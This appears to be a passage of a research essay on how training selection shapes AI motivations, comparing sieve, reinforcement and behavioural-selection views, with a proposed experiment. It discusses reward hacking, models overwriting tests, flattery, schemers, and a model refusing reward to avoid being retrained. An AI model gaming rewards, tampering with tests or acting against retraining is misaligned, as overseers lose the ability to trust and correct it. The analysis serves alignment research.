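Selection favors the motivation developers intended less whenever the reward has flaws, because a model that follows instructions honestly will pass up some reward.

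A filter can do little to tell the three apart. Under the replicator equation, two motivations that produce the same behaviour have the same pass rate, so the odds between them never change. Which one prevails depends on the starting bias, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an implicit prior. Pre-training is one source of this bias. Simplicity may favour a single general aim over a long list of drives, speed may favour quick habits over reasoning about the future, and the large number of possible long-term goals may favour schemers. These considerations point in different directions, and nobody has measured their relative weight.

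*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (Mallen, 2026) explains why the distinction matters even though the filter can't detect it. A model that cheats on tests out of a narrow habit will probably keep cheating on tests, while one that cheats because it wants reward may look for new ways to get it when they become available.

The three views lead to different expectations.

| Case | Training as a sieve | Training as reinforcement | Behavioral selection model |
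|---|---|---|---|
| A high-scoring exploit that the model never samples | Enough training finds it | It doesn't spread | It doesn't spread, and older habits remain |
| The same answers, reached through different reasoning | The same model results | Different models result | Different models can result |
| An early penalty for a crude exploit | No lasting effect | The model may never try a subtler version | The basic model doesn't cover the order of events |
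| Reward without finishing the task, or the finished task without reward | The model takes the reward | The model usually finishes the task | Depends on which motivation the prior favours |

The simple sieve fits the first two cases poorly. Rare exploits spread only after models had sampled them, and Azarbal and colleagues found that training on honest answers increased cheating. But the kept text in that experiment included the reasoning, so a sieve that acts on whole texts could also explain the result. The last row is Turner's own test for a reward optimizer, and would reveal the most about motives. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a related test in which developers credibly offer reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker should accept, but a model that wants to keep its influence should refuse, since accepting would give developers a reason to retrain it.

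Mallen acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection and cultural change, and that reflection may turn out to be the main influence on AI motives. As an example of cultural change, if many copies of an AI share a memory store, a note that the copies keep reusing can spread without any training.

A pattern can cause its own selection without wanting to be selected, though it is easy to mistake one for the other. Burian credits Godfrey-Smith with showing how much confusion comes from treating genes as agents with aims. Similarly, if graders prefer flattering answers, a habit of flattery spreads without having any aim, and its spread is not evidence that the model has one.

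### From filtering to goal-directedness

A model trained only to predict text has no obvious reason to steer events toward a result. The argument that filtering could change this has three premises:

1. The filter scores outcomes, such as whether a program works, and ignores how the model got there.
2. Computations that track the outcome, by checking progress and choosing the next step accordingly, succeed on more kinds of task than fixed habits do.
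3. Training on the kept outputs passes these computations on.

If all three hold, outcome-tracking should become more common over successive rounds.

#### Outcomes and the range of tasks

The first premise fits test suites and answer checkers better than it fits filters that grade each step, because grading the steps weakens the link between reaching an outcome and passing the filter. But Mallen and Shlegeris say that grading the steps gives no protection against schemers, which would do whatever the grader rewarded.

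How far the second premise holds depends on how varied the tasks are. Suppose a fixed habit succeeds 90% of the time on one kind of task and 10% on all others, while outcome-tracking succeeds 60% of the time on everything. If all the tasks are of the first kind, selection favours the habit. Across ten equally common kinds, the habit averages only 18%, and the odds in favour of outcome-tracking more than triple every round. But a model could also learn a separate habit for each of the ten kinds and succeed 90% of the time. Selection would then favour outcome-tracking only if more than 37.5% of the tasks were of new kinds the model had no habit for.

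This is the main disagreement about kludges. Mallen and Shlegeris expect novelty to favour general motives, and compare this with how language models learn general patterns instead of memorizing each text. But they think it quite plausible that developers use so few kinds of reward that one drive for each would be enough. Turner, on the other side, also concedes that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward on all of them, while each specialized skill is strengthened only on its own tasks.

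The experiments support both possibilities. The general habit of overwriting the tests took over, while the task-specific wrong programs in Chuyifei Zhang's runs did not spread. This shows that general habits have an advantage, but overwriting tests doesn't require tracking anything. Zhu and colleagues' agents are better evidence for outcome-tracking because they learned to recover from mistakes, which a fixed sequence of steps can't do. However, they learned through reinforcement learning on long tasks, not filtered fine-tuning.

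#### Inherited traits that aren't goals

A model could inherit everything that helped it pass the filter and still have no goal in any strong sense. As Turner's example of the red object shows, training can't separate a goal from whatever always occurs with it. Careful habits, such as rereading the question, can also look like the pursuit of an outcome until the model is in a situation where they don't help.

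The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment with deliberately flawed rewards partly tested this. Training on some exploits made others more common, so something more general than a set of separate habits had spread. It might have been a goal of getting high scores or a looser tendency to give graders what they seem to want. Mallen and Shlegeris also mention a model, studied by Anthropic researchers, that aimed to hack rewards when it wrote code but behaved well in chat, as a kludge would.

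The question is difficult partly because it is unclear what would count as a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes inferring goals from behaviour from finding them inside the network, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their definition of a motivation could describe any behaviour, if each response counted as something the model seeks in that context. They treat motivations as a way to predict what a model will do, and those predictions can be tested. Attributing a goal to a model is worthwhile if it predicts the model's behaviour in new situations better than a list of habits does.

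#### Goals copied from people

Pre-training may already have given the model the goals that filtering is supposed to create. Human writing is full of people who make plans, meet obstacles and try again, and a model that predicts such writing well can produce the same behaviour. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* lists early exposure to human content among the differences between AI training and natural selection. A model has to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that these concepts will shape its motives.

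This objection changes the argument's conclusion more than it weakens it. A filter can make goal-directed behaviour more common without creating it, as it can with praise. Most of the evidence on sharpening suggests the same. But if the behaviour comes from imitation, the goals are more likely, at least at first, to be recognizably human than to be arbitrary by-products of the filter.

An experiment could separate the contributions of imitation and filtering. Researchers would run the loop once with a few kinds of task and once with many, keeping the number of training texts the same, and repeat both runs with a filter that keeps outputs at random. They would then test every model, including the original, on new tasks where the usual steps fail but other steps work. If imitation explains everything, the original model and the randomly filtered ones should adapt as well as the rest. If the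 argument from filtering is right, the models trained with a working filter should adapt better, and those trained on many kinds of task should adapt best.
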